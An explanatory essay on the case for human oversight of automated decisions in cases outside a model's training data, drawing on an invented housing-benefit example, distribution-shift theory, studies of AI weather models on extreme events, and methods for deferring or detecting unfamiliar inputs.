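# Human oversight of automated decisions in situations no model was trained on

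## What is the argument for keeping people in charge of unforeseen cases?

Councils, banks and hospitals use predictive systems, software that estimates an outcome from data on past cases and then recommends or makes a decision based on it. Human oversight means that people deliberately monitor such a system and can correct, stop or replace its decisions. One common argument for oversight is based on cases that the past data do not cover.

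In an invented example, a council that pays housing benefit uses a predictive system to check claimants' bank records each month for undeclared income. The system learned from 300,000 old claims, in which forty small payments from forty different people nearly always meant a business on the side. One month a widow's account shows that pattern because her neighbours have given money for her husband's funeral. Three days later, the whole sum goes to the undertaker. The system estimates a 94% chance of undeclared income and recommends stopping her benefit. A clerk who opens the bank statement sees the undertaker's name and understands within a minute what happened.

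The system's training distribution is the range and frequency of cases in those 300,000 claims. The widow's claim is an unforeseen case because the training data contains no claims of its kind and the builders did not plan for it. If the clerk keeps the benefit running against the recommendation, that is an override. If the software had passed the claim to her without deciding it, that would have been deferral. If she had glanced at the 94% and clicked "confirm", psychologists would call that automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking.

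### The five premises

The argument for giving the clerk the last word runs like this:

1. Predictive systems meet unforeseen cases.
2. They do badly on them, much worse than on cases like those they learned from.
3. They cannot reliably flag them.
4. People can recognise such cases and judge them.
5. Someone must answer for the result, and software cannot.

When a wrong decision would have grave consequences, a person should keep both the power to decide unforeseen cases and the responsibility for those decisions.

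The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it argues that oversight becomes "essential" when real conditions differ from those the designers assumed, because a person can deal with the exceptional case. The EDPS adds that the person needs enough time to react and an interface that lets them act.

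The conclusion fails or weakens if any one premise is false. If the builders had foreseen every case, the clerk would have nothing to decide. If the system did as well on strange claims as on ordinary ones, her review would only add delay. The Covid-19 pandemic tested these two premises on a large scale, though crudely. *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) describes a Bank of England survey, conducted in August 2020, of 26 banks that together held around 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of them reported that the pandemic had hurt their models' performance. The Bank thought the likely cause was a downturn that nobody could have forecast from economic data or historical predictors alone. This is decent evidence that models perform worse in unfamiliar conditions, though the survey only distinguished small effects from large ones.

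The argument depends on the premise that software can't be relied on to flag unforeseen cases. If it could, deferral would be enough. The software would hand over the widow's claim, the clerk would decide it, and nobody would need to watch the rest. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes handover, where a person takes over once the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, from error detection, where a person has to notice that an output is wrong, and ranks error detection as more demanding. Under this argument, people have to detect errors because systems may not hand over cases when they should.

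The EDPS shares that doubt. Systems are often poor at assessing their own limits, and one that registers high uncertainty may still have no way to pass the case on. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), which deals with AI tools for unemployment-benefit claims, describes systems that fail to recognise when they have too little information to make any decision, where a competent official would gather more.

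The widow's case also poses a problem in principle, because her month may be identical to a market trader's in the columns that the software reads. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two cases leave the same record but call for different verdicts, a monitor that reads only the record must get one of them wrong, and adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. The paper is about whether an AI agent has drifted from its goal, but the same logic applies here. It gives the example of a bibliography, where a reference to a real paper and a reference to an invented one can look equally complete, and only a search of the literature will tell them apart. No flag can therefore be perfect, but one that catches most odd cases and misses some could still be useful.

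It also counts against the clerk if she has only the same columns. She does better than the software because she can open the statement, read the undertaker's name and telephone the claimant. So the premise that people can recognise and judge such cases depends on what the council lets them see, and on whether they look. If the premise is false, review adds delay and perhaps new mistakes. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list better judgement of single or unusual cases among the hopes that people attach to oversight, but they also report critics' complaint that there is little evidence that people and systems together reliably decide better than either alone. The policy scholar Ben Green, quoted in *Humanwashing* (2026), calls it "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively. *AI Agents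 Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that oversight matters most in rare events, which are also what automation leaves people least prepared for.

Without the premise that someone must answer for the result, the argument is only a claim about accuracy, and it would fail once a model beat the clerk at strange claims as well as ordinary ones. *No One to Blame* (2026) gives the usual reason for the premise, which is that nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse. Courts have been unsympathetic to attempts to avoid liability by blaming the system. Li and colleagues describe the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument.

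In that case, the company had to answer. The premise shows that someone must, but it takes a further argument to show that it should be the clerk at the screen. Sterz and colleagues supply part of that argument. They hold that an overseer is morally responsible when she has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation and control over her own actions. To be effective, she must also want to reduce the risk. A clerk who cannot see the bank statement, or whose override has no effect, does not meet the conditions for responsibility, so blaming her for the widow's lost benefit would be unfair as well as useless.

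The conclusion covers only grave decisions, which matters because human attention is scarce. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposed system for allocating humanitarian aid, sets limits on automation according to how serious a mistake would be. Technology may change the work quickly where an error would only waste a trip. If an error could deprive someone of aid, the software may queue cases for review but may not reject anyone on its own.

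### Shifts in the data and the single odd case

Writers on machine learning often discuss this as distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and those it is now applied to. It has three standard kinds. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses x for the inputs (for a lender, what the application form contains) and y for the outcome (whether the borrower repays).

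| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Lending example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(x) | The link from inputs to outcome, P(y given x) | A lender that learned from employees now gets freelancers, who repay as well as employees with the same income and debts. |
| Label shift | How common each outcome is, P(y) | What the cases with each outcome look like, P(x given y) | In a recession more borrowers default, but on paper the defaulters look like those of earlier years. |
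| Concept shift | The link from inputs to outcome, P(y given x) | Possibly everything visible on the form | A pilot's salary, long the mark of a safe borrower, stops being one when airlines begin to cut jobs. |

Acting on a model's predictions can itself cause a shift in the data. The textbook gives the example of a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, all the applicants start wearing Oxfords without becoming any more creditworthy. This changes both the model's inputs and the relationship between shoes and repayment.

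No method can protect a model without some assumption about how new cases relate to old ones. The textbook's proof is a thought experiment about a classifier that tells cats from dogs. The pictures stay exactly the same, but every label flips, so each "cat" is now a "dog". No one could detect the change from the pictures alone. The same problem would arise in lending if applicants looked just as they did before but the good and bad risks had switched, and the lender would not find out until the loans fell due.

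Actual shifts are milder, and their type isn't known in advance. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on 134,804 loans that the online lender LendingClub made in 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The observed default rate was 15.6% for the earlier loans and 23.3% for the later ones. The models ranked borrowers by risk about equally well in both years, though not very well in either. For the later loans, their estimated probabilities missed the observed default rates by seven to eight percentage points on average. Shifting all the estimates by one constant removed between 64% and 93% of that error. This looks like label shift, but Shoeibi and colleagues decline to name a cause. The dataset leaves out loans that were still unresolved, so part of the rise in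 the default rate may come from which loans were included. Their correction also used the 2016 outcomes, which a lender would not have had when deciding.

None of those borrowers need have been strange. A shift is a fact about a population of cases, and the repair for it can be statistical, with no clerk reading any file. An unforeseen case is a fact about one case, and here the statistical repairs give out. The textbook's standard correction for covariate shift shows where. It gives each old case a weight,

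weight(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

so that old cases resembling the new population count for more when the model learns again. If freelancers made up 2% of old applicants and make up 20% of new ones, each old freelancer counts ten times. If there were no freelancers at all, the denominator is zero and the weight infinite, which is the formula's way of breaking down: no old case exists to weigh. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) finds a matching gap on the side of concept shift. Where new inputs have no counterpart in the old data, the usual measure of a change in the link between inputs and outcome is ill-defined, since the old data contain no link to compare with.

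The widow's claim is even harder. Her inputs resemble those of hundreds of people in the old data, all of them traders. Her case differs from theirs because of a funeral, which the data have no column to record.

### Rare, new to the model, new to everyone

Some rare cases are unfamiliar to the model but not unforeseen, because its builders know they exist. For example, the council's files might include a few dozen claimants who are fishermen and receive their whole year's income in two months. The model may handle their claims badly, but the builders can write a rule for them, collect more examples or send every such claim to a specialist.

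Other cases are new only to the model. Nothing like them is in the data, but a person can judge them from ordinary knowledge. The funeral collection is one example. Another is the psychologist Paul Meehl's much-quoted case of the broken leg, in which a good statistical forecast says a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that he has broken his leg would know to disregard it.

Some cases are new to people as well as to the model. In the spring of 2020, a loan officer had to guess whether a hotel worker would repay a loan while the hotel was closed and the state was paying her wages. The lender's model had no such borrowers in its training data, and the loan officer had never dealt with one either.

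The argument is strongest for cases that are new to the model but familiar to people, because these are the only cases where all five premises clearly hold. The person has relevant knowledge that the software lacks, and the gap is wide, since everybody knows what a funeral is. When cases are rare but known, the builders can do much of the work in advance, including arranging the handover. When cases are new to both people and the model, the claim that people judge well is no longer obviously supported. People might still reason better than the model from general knowledge, but that needs separate evidence. Someone must still answer for the decision, which raises the uncomfortable possibility that a person will have to answer for a guess.

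Which cases are new also depends on the model. Software trained on a few million newspaper articles might recognize a funeral collection, provided someone gave it the bank statement.

### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

A person "in charge" can have at least three different jobs. The European Commission's expert group on AI calls them human-in-the-loop, where a person approves each decision before it takes effect; human-on-the-loop, where a person monitors a running system and may intervene; and human-in-command, where a person decides where the system may operate and what it may do there. *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, describes these approaches as different degrees of oversight.

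In a hospital, different people usually do these jobs. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiology department with an AI tool that reads scans. A radiologist corrects the tool's report on one patient. A clinical lead who sees a pattern of errors suspends the tool for the affected conditions. A governance committee restricts it to certain groups of patients.

These jobs protect against unforeseen cases in different ways. A clerk who must approve every decision to stop a benefit will be sent the widow's case, and will save her benefit if she reads the file. A supervisor who watches monthly totals will almost certainly miss it, because one wrongly stopped benefit barely changes them, but she is better placed to notice a pandemic. Setting limits has the advantage of working even when nobody notices that a case is odd. If a council forbids the software to stop any payment by itself, the widow is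 protected for the time being. But somebody still has to decide her claim, and a hurried clerk may get it wrong.

The argument alone doesn't establish which of these arrangements to use. *AllotNet* notes that EU law requires effective human oversight of systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential form, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

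### The rival positions

Three other views compete with this argument. Those who would follow the formula think people override the system in the wrong cases so often that the council would do less harm overall by always following its recommendations, even if that occasionally fails someone like the widow. Those who would build more general models expect that a model trained on very broad data and used for many tasks will leave fewer and fewer cases that a person understands but the software gets wrong. Those who would rely on institutions and safe design accept most of the argument's premises, but they would test systems before use, add safeguards that halt a system outside its intended conditions, and require organisations to show that their oversight works before relying on it, rather than depend on a lone reviewer.

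## Why do models fail on cases unlike their training data?

If predictive systems do much worse on unforeseen cases than on familiar ones, the reason lies in how they learn. Training software tries out many possible rules for turning inputs into an estimate, and keeps the rule with the smallest average error on past cases:

average error = (error on case 1 + error on case 2 + … + error on case n) / n

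Training scores a rule by its average error on the cases on file. If a kind of case is missing from the file, two rules that differ only in how they treat it get the same score. Rare cases affect the score only slightly. If one claim in 10,000 comes from a fisherman, getting that claim completely wrong adds only one ten-thousandth to a rule's average error.

### Two curves through the same four days

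Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many patients will arrive with heat-related illness, given the day's highest temperature t. It has records for four days, and two formulas fit them:

line: admissions = t − 14

curve: admissions = t − 14 + (t − 24)(t − 26)(t − 28)(t − 30) / 96

| Temperature (°C) | Admissions on file | Line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 26 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
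| 28 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 30 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 36 | none | 22 | 82 |
| 40 | none | 26 | 306 |

One of the brackets in the second formula equals zero on each of the four days, so the extra term is zero and both formulas have an average error of zero. The formulas differ by at most a fifth of a patient between 24 and 30 degrees, but by sixty patients at 36 degrees. Real admissions vary by several patients from day to day, so even a few hundred more mild days would hardly help to tell the formulas apart.

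Training still has to produce one rule. The four days don't settle which one, so the choice depends on something else, such as the type of formula the builders allowed or a preference for simple ones. That preference would pick the line, which might be right, but the data leave the answer at 36 degrees open. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the record*, a study of weather forecasts, that skilful extrapolation needs explicit assumptions about how a relationship continues past the data. A doctor who knows how heatstroke sets in might have grounds for expecting the steeper curve, but they would come from physiology and not from the hospital's file.

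### A ceiling on the error

Can anything be guaranteed about a rule once the cases change? The best-known answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a rule that answers yes or no, they prove that

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + ½ × distance + λ

When the distance comes from samples, the full theorem adds an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

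The error on old cases is the share that the rule gets wrong, and a lender can read it off its own records. (Strictly, this too is an estimate from a sample.)

The distance measures how much the old and new cases differ for this type of model. Any two rules that the model could have learned disagree on some share of the old cases and some share of the new ones. The distance is twice the largest gap between those shares for any pair of rules, so it lies between 0 and 2. Calculating it doesn't require outcomes, because whether two rules disagree about an applicant doesn't depend on whether she repays. In practice, Ben-David and colleagues approximate such distances by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. The more accurately it does so, the larger the estimated distance.

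The last term, λ (lambda), shows whether any single rule could have worked for both sets. It is the smallest sum of error on the old cases and error on the new cases that one rule could achieve, even if chosen with full hindsight.

For example, if a lender's model is wrong on 5% of past applicants, the distance is 0.3 and λ is 6%, then the model is guaranteed to be wrong on at most 5 + 15 + 6 = 26% of new applicants, though this bound is loose.

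The ceiling on the error guarantees nothing in the hospital example. Suppose the hospital only wants to know whether admissions will exceed 50. On the four old days, the line and the curve both give "no". On any day of 36 degrees or more that the hospital is likely to face, the line gives "no" and the curve gives "yes". The rate of disagreement rises from 0% to 100%, so the distance is 2 and the ceiling is at least 100%, which every rule satisfies. This holds even if one of the two formulas is exactly right and λ is zero. The hospital's chosen formula may still turn out to be perfect, because the ceiling only limits how large the error can be.

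λ cannot be known without outcomes from the new cases, because one of the two error rates it adds together is the error rate on those cases. In the textbook's example of cats and dogs with flipped labels, the distance is zero and a good classifier's error on the old pictures is close to zero. But any rule's error rates under the old and new labels add up to 100%, so λ is 100% even though the other two quantities are at or near zero.

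Later work has not solved this problem. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) states that the best rule for the new cases cannot be estimated when none of them has a label, and that researchers usually just assume the old and new labels are somehow related. Ben-David and colleagues also assume this. In their example, an email provider adapts a spam filter from one group of users to a new user, and they assume that people generally agree on what spam is. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) reports that λ is usually intractable to compute and makes the ceiling very loose. It replaces λ with the difference between the true labelling rules of the two sets, but this difference also depends on outcomes. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a method for estimating λ once some of the new cases have labels.

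A lender can therefore wait for some of its new loans to fall due and then retrain. Ben-David and colleagues work out how much weight to give a few labelled new cases against many old ones. The council in the widow's case can't do this, because it has one unusual claim and has to decide it now. The theorem also limits only the average error over a whole population of new cases, so an error rate of 26% among new claimants doesn't show whether the model is right about her.

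The theory shows that good results on past data guarantee little about unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't show whether models do fail on them. Weather forecasting is a good way to check, because forecasters make enormous numbers of predictions and find out within days whether they were right.

### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They deleted strong storms from a model's training data to create a "gray swan", an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

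The model was FourCastNet, a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts it six hours later, then repeats the step. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Sun and colleagues prepared five versions of the 1979–2015 data and trained five models on each, starting from different random settings. They tested the 25 models on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms, and counted a storm as Category 5 if ERA5 showed less than 970 hectopascals (hPa) for at least twelve hours.

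| Training data | What Sun and colleagues took out | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random cut | A quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About as good as with the full data |
| No strong cyclones | All data with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, roughly Categories 3 to 5 (also a quarter) | Pressure hardly fell below 980 hPa |
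| None in the Western Pacific | The same, but only in that ocean basin | In that basin, every storm intensified; 3 of 13 forecasts matched the full version |
| None in the North Atlantic | The same, but only in that ocean basin | In that basin, every storm intensified, though less accurately than with the full data |

Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a single day in 2023, shows how bad the failure was. The models trained on the full data and on the random cut predicted this intensification about a day late, and nearly all of their 255 forecasts reached Category 5 pressure. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first, with no sign in the output that it was wrong. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report in SIAM News that the pressure in these forecasts never dropped below 980 hPa, while ERA5 shows 960 hPa.

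Across all 20 storms, the models trained without strong cyclones did reasonably well for about a day, until the real storm neared 988 hPa, and then their predicted storms almost stopped strengthening. When the researchers started the forecasts later, with the storm already below that pressure, the models predicted it would weaken, back towards the range in their training data. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

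The random cut rules out the simplest explanation, that the models had too little data. Sun and colleagues blame the missing examples rather than bad physics. The forecasts did violate the balance between pressure and wind found in real cyclones, within about 200 kilometres of the centre, but the models trained on the full data violated it about as badly and still forecast the storms. The training data still included low pressures, because storms outside the tropics regularly reach them, but those storms draw their energy from a different source, and training on them didn't help.

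Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. It might not have, because the inputs implicitly contain the location, and a model could have learned that strong cyclones only happen in certain places. A model seems able to handle a new case that differs from its training cases in some respects, as long as the same mechanism produces both. By analogy, the council's software would probably gain from another city's files on funeral collections, but nothing from files on another 100,000 market traders.

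### How a good average hid the failure

The models trained without strong cyclones did about as well on the usual tests as the models trained on the full data. Their scores were similar for global weather, tropical weather, cyclone paths and weaker cyclones. A weather service choosing between the models on these scores would have had no reason to avoid the one that missed every Category 5 storm.

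The same arithmetic applies to a council comparing two systems on 10,000 claims, ten of which involve funeral collections. One system gets 9,600 claims right, including all ten funerals, and scores 96.0%. The other gets every funeral wrong but does equally well on the rest, and scores 95.9%. That difference is easy to miss. If the council draws its test cases from the same file as its training cases, as developers commonly do, the test won't contain any funerals either, and both systems will score the same.

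A high average score is therefore very weak evidence about unforeseen cases, though not every model with a high score has such a failure. To find out, someone has to think of the kind of case in advance and test for it, as Sun and colleagues did with cyclones, so this can't be done for cases that no one can think of.

The experiment covers one AI weather model, FourCastNet, and one kind of weather. Training each of the 25 versions took about a week on four specialised processors, and the researchers chose FourCastNet partly because newer models take much more computing power to train. They expect other AI weather models to fail in the same way because those models learn in the same way, but they describe this as speculation.

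### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested more models on more kinds of weather, but only on extremes that had actually occurred. They divided the world's land into small cells and found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in each cell for each calendar month over the period 1979 to 2017. Anything beyond those values in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020 alone, although one heatwave can account for many of the heat records.

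One study compared HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) and with versions of the first two set up for daily forecasting. HRES calculates the weather from equations for how the atmosphere moves.

Across all weather in 2020, the AI models GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than the physics-based model HRES at most ranges, and all three AI models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every range, with the widest gap in forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the forecasts for each place had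 a soft upper limit near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew, and it only mildly underestimated the largest heat and wind records.

The AI models also tended to go wrong on the same events. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models' shared training data is the cause. If so, a second model trained on the same history is a poor check on the first.

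In KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), study co-author Engelke explains the result by noting that the laws of physics still hold when the atmosphere enters a state nobody has observed. The hospital had the same problem, but here there is a good reason to prefer one of the curves.

### Newer models did better

Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who was not involved in the study, said when it came out that its AI models belonged to an "older generation" (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Those models give a single forecast, while newer ones give an ensemble of several dozen possible futures, from which a forecaster can estimate the chance of a record. Zhang and colleagues thought the newer models would probably have the same problem, since they learn from the same historical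 data. In October 2026, two groups tested that prediction and found it was wrong for heat.

Both groups also object to how the original study compared the models. An AI model that gives a single forecast learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that tomorrow will reach 38 degrees and a one-in-four chance that it will reach 42, and the old record is 40. The average is 39, so a perfect forecast of the average never predicts a record. If someone then picks out only the days that broke the record, that forecast will be three degrees too low on all of them. The more extreme the days they pick, the larger the shortfall can become. HRES simulates one possible future, so it will sometimes predict 42. The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found are therefore not enough to show that a model can't extrapolate.

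In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared how two AI ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, and the European Centre's physics-based ensemble forecast heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. On record days, the AI ensembles' average forecasts were off by 1.4 to 2.9 degrees, depending on the forecast range, and the physics-based ensemble's by 2.8 to 4.1. The AI ensembles' advantage was smaller against readings from 5,778 weather stations, where they missed about half of the records completely and the physics-based ensemble missed 62–63%.

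Wessel and colleagues counted records against the years up to 2017. Van Velthoven and colleagues report that WeatherNext 2's 2022 forecasts came from a version trained on data up to 2021, so some of the "record" heat may not have been new to it. They avoid this problem by counting records against all the years up to 2021. They tested four AI ensembles, using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics-based ensemble, by 18–34% on heat records and 34–41% on cold records. Ten days ahead, the advantage on heat had shrunk to 2–10%. On wind, three of the four did 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, did 29% worse.

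The AI ensembles' lead on heat widened for the most extreme records, which seems to contradict what Zhang and colleagues found, but this is weak evidence that AI ensembles are good at predicting the worst heat when it comes. Only 28 readings in the whole year were that extreme, and most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often. On the 28 readings themselves, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones.

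Van Velthoven and colleagues also reran the comparison of single forecasts for 2020. For heat and cold records two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against the European Centre's own analysis. Zhang and colleagues had partly anticipated this by testing every model against the European Centre's analysis. HRES still did better, even against a version of GraphCast that had received extra training on that same data. To avoid picking days by their outcome, they also looked separately at events that both models had forecast as records, and HRES did better again. For wind records that occurred, HRES also had smaller errors in the rerun, whichever dataset was used as the reference.

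Results from newer models contradict the claim that AI models generally fail on record heat, and part of the original evidence for that claim was an artifact of the comparison method. The evidence on cyclones is stronger. Researchers compared versions of the same model trained with and without strong storms, so neither objection applies to the difference between them. Wessel and colleagues say their own results don't rule out limits on extrapolation, and they leave open whether AI models can forecast cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record.

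Heat might also be easier for models because temperature records are local. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that conditions that break one place's record may appear elsewhere in a global model's training data. A temperature unheard of in London is normal on a summer's day in Seville. Models trained without strong cyclones from any ocean had no comparable examples to learn from. Models trained without the cyclones of a single ocean could learn from the other oceans, and they performed much better. Performance seems to depend on whether the training data contain the mechanism anywhere, and whether an event is called "unprecedented" is a poor guide to that.

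The argument about oversight therefore needs a narrower claim about poor performance, which is that models can fail badly on cases that work differently from anything in their data. They may still do well on cases that are only more extreme, or new to one place. The widow's claim belongs with the failures because the old claims don't contain what makes her payments innocent.

### What beat the models was a set of equations

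HRES, which did better than the AI models on record-breaking weather in the study by Zhang and colleagues, is also software. None of these studies measured whether a meteorologist would have caught the storm or the heatwave that a model missed. Weather services employ people to adjust forecasts, but Wessel and colleagues list those judgements among the things their comparison leaves out. The weather evidence therefore supports the claim that models can fail on unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't show whether people do better.

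If a model fails because its data run out, a rival remedy is for its builders to add knowledge from another source. Zhang and colleagues advise weather services to keep running physics-based models alongside AI ones. Like Sun and colleagues, they also suggest using physics-based models to simulate extreme events and adding the results to the training data. Sun and colleagues note that reweighting the existing data won't help with events that are missing from it. For heat, a simpler fix may even be enough. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, the share of records it missed completely fell from around 40% to 9–16%, matching the AI models, though it still did worse on their overall scores for extremes.

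These remedies work in meteorology because its equations hold even for storms nobody has recorded. There are no such equations for predicting who is cheating on housing benefit, so the council's nearest equivalent is the clerk's knowledge of what people do when a neighbour dies, which also comes from outside the 300,000 old claims. The council could write some of that knowledge into a rule, but only for situations it thinks of beforehand.

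## Can a system tell that a case is outside its experience?

The council wouldn't need to anticipate every strange claim if the software could recognise such claims and pass them to a clerk. To do that, the software would have to calculate some number that differs between strange claims and ordinary ones. The obvious candidate is the model's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

### Chow's rule

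C. K. Chow, an early researcher on character recognition, published the standard rule for this in 1970. The system passes a case on when

estimated chance of error > cost of a referral / cost of an error

Suppose a referral counts as a loss of 1 and an error as a loss of 10. If the chance of error is e, deciding the case has an average loss of 10 × e, so referring it is better whenever e is above 0.1. The software therefore decides a case with an estimated 0.03 chance of error and refers one with an estimated 0.2 chance. If the estimates are correct, no other way of choosing referrals has a lower average loss.

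In an unforeseen case, the model might estimate a 0.01 chance of error when the true chance is 0.5. Letting the software decide would then cost 5 on average, five times as much as a referral. But the rule compares only the estimate of 0.01 with the threshold of 0.1, so the software will decide this case and every later one like it. The council could assign a higher cost to errors, but the software would keep deciding such cases until an error cost more than 100 times as much as a referral. At that point, it would also refer every ordinary case with an estimated chance of error above 1%.

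The estimates don't have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. Estimating 0.01 for a case with a true error probability of 0.09 does no harm if both are below the threshold, but large mistakes can do harm. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were far off. Large mistakes are most likely in unforeseen cases, and the output may give no sign of them, as with the forecasts for Hurricane Lee.

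The widow's claim goes wrong in another way. The software gave a 94% chance of undeclared income, so its estimated chance of error was 6%. Suppose that estimate is right, and six of every hundred claims that look like hers are innocent. With the costs above, letting the software decide all hundred costs 60 and referring them costs 100. Under Chow's rule the software therefore decides them all, and the widow is one of the six people who wrongly lose their benefit. The rule has worked correctly for those costs, but if the council sets the cost of an error at 20, the threshold drops to 0.05 and all hundred claims go to the clerk.

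### Confidence, distance and likelihood

Because a model's estimate of its own error can be wrong, researchers have looked for more direct signs that a case is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the main methods, mostly on image classifiers, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. ("Out-of-distribution" means from outside the training distribution.) One of their measures is the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so random guessing would score 50%.

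The simplest detectors use confidence. A classifier gives a score to each class it was trained on, then turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of class k = exp(score of k) / (sum of exp(score) over all classes)

The detector flags an image if its largest share is below some threshold. Suppose a classifier trained only on cars and trucks receives a photo of a dog, and something in the photo matches a feature that separates trucks from cars. If "truck" scores 6 and "car" scores 1, the share for "truck" is 99.3%. The formula has no share for "neither", so a high share only means that the photo looks much more like a truck than like a car.

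Confidence scores can mislead about both familiar and unfamiliar images. Many photos in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, show several objects. Models trained on ImageNet give these photos low confidence even though they are familiar, and the detectors could tell them from unfamiliar images only about 60% of the time. Pictures of striped textures, a category absent from ImageNet, got confidence scores similar to those of familiar photos, and every confidence method did about as well as chance at telling the two apart.

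Other detectors measure distance from the training data. A neural network reduces an image to a list of numbers, called features, before it scores the classes. The builder averages the features of the training images in each class. The detector then measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest average and flags the image if the distance is large. The common version uses Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions where the training images vary a lot.

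Distance detectors can fail because training only produces features that help to separate the classes in the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so the dogs' features landed among the cats' and the distance detector scored 53.7%. The distance measure also adds up many features that are irrelevant to what makes an image unfamiliar. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to select the useful features, scores rose by more than ten percentage points on average. A builder who has no such images can't do this, and the features that worked best for one collection of unfamiliar images made the detector worse at spotting others.

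A likelihood detector uses a model of the inputs themselves. The model estimates p(x), how likely an input x is among familiar cases, and the detector flags inputs with a low p(x). This sounds like the right quantity, yet several earlier studies found models that gave unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. Li and colleagues argue that the chance that a case came from somewhere else depends on a ratio,

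p(x among unfamiliar cases) / p(x among familiar cases),

and the detector only has the bottom half of it. In their example, each case is a single number. Familiar cases average 0 and unfamiliar ones average 2, with the same bell-shaped spread of 1. A perfect model of the familiar cases flags numbers far from 0 on either side, and it ranks an unfamiliar case as stranger than a familiar one 86% of the time. A hopelessly wrong model, centred far below zero, treats every higher number as less likely and manages 92%. It does better because the unfamiliar cases happen to lie on the high side, which nobody could have known from the familiar ones.

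Li and colleagues conclude that these methods answer a different question from the one people care about. Confidence shows whether the label is in doubt, and distance shows whether the features are unusual. They also tested the usual repairs:

- Adding an "other" class to the training data works for unfamiliar cases that resemble the examples in that class. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its "other" examples, put bottles and cans in "other" but often failed on hamsters and mice.
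- Training a model to give low confidence on a broad set of odd images improved detection on most of their tests. It also cut the model's accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of images that it ought to recognise.
- Measuring how unsure a model is about its own parameters becomes less useful as familiar data accumulate, because that uncertainty shrinks whether or not strange cases exist.
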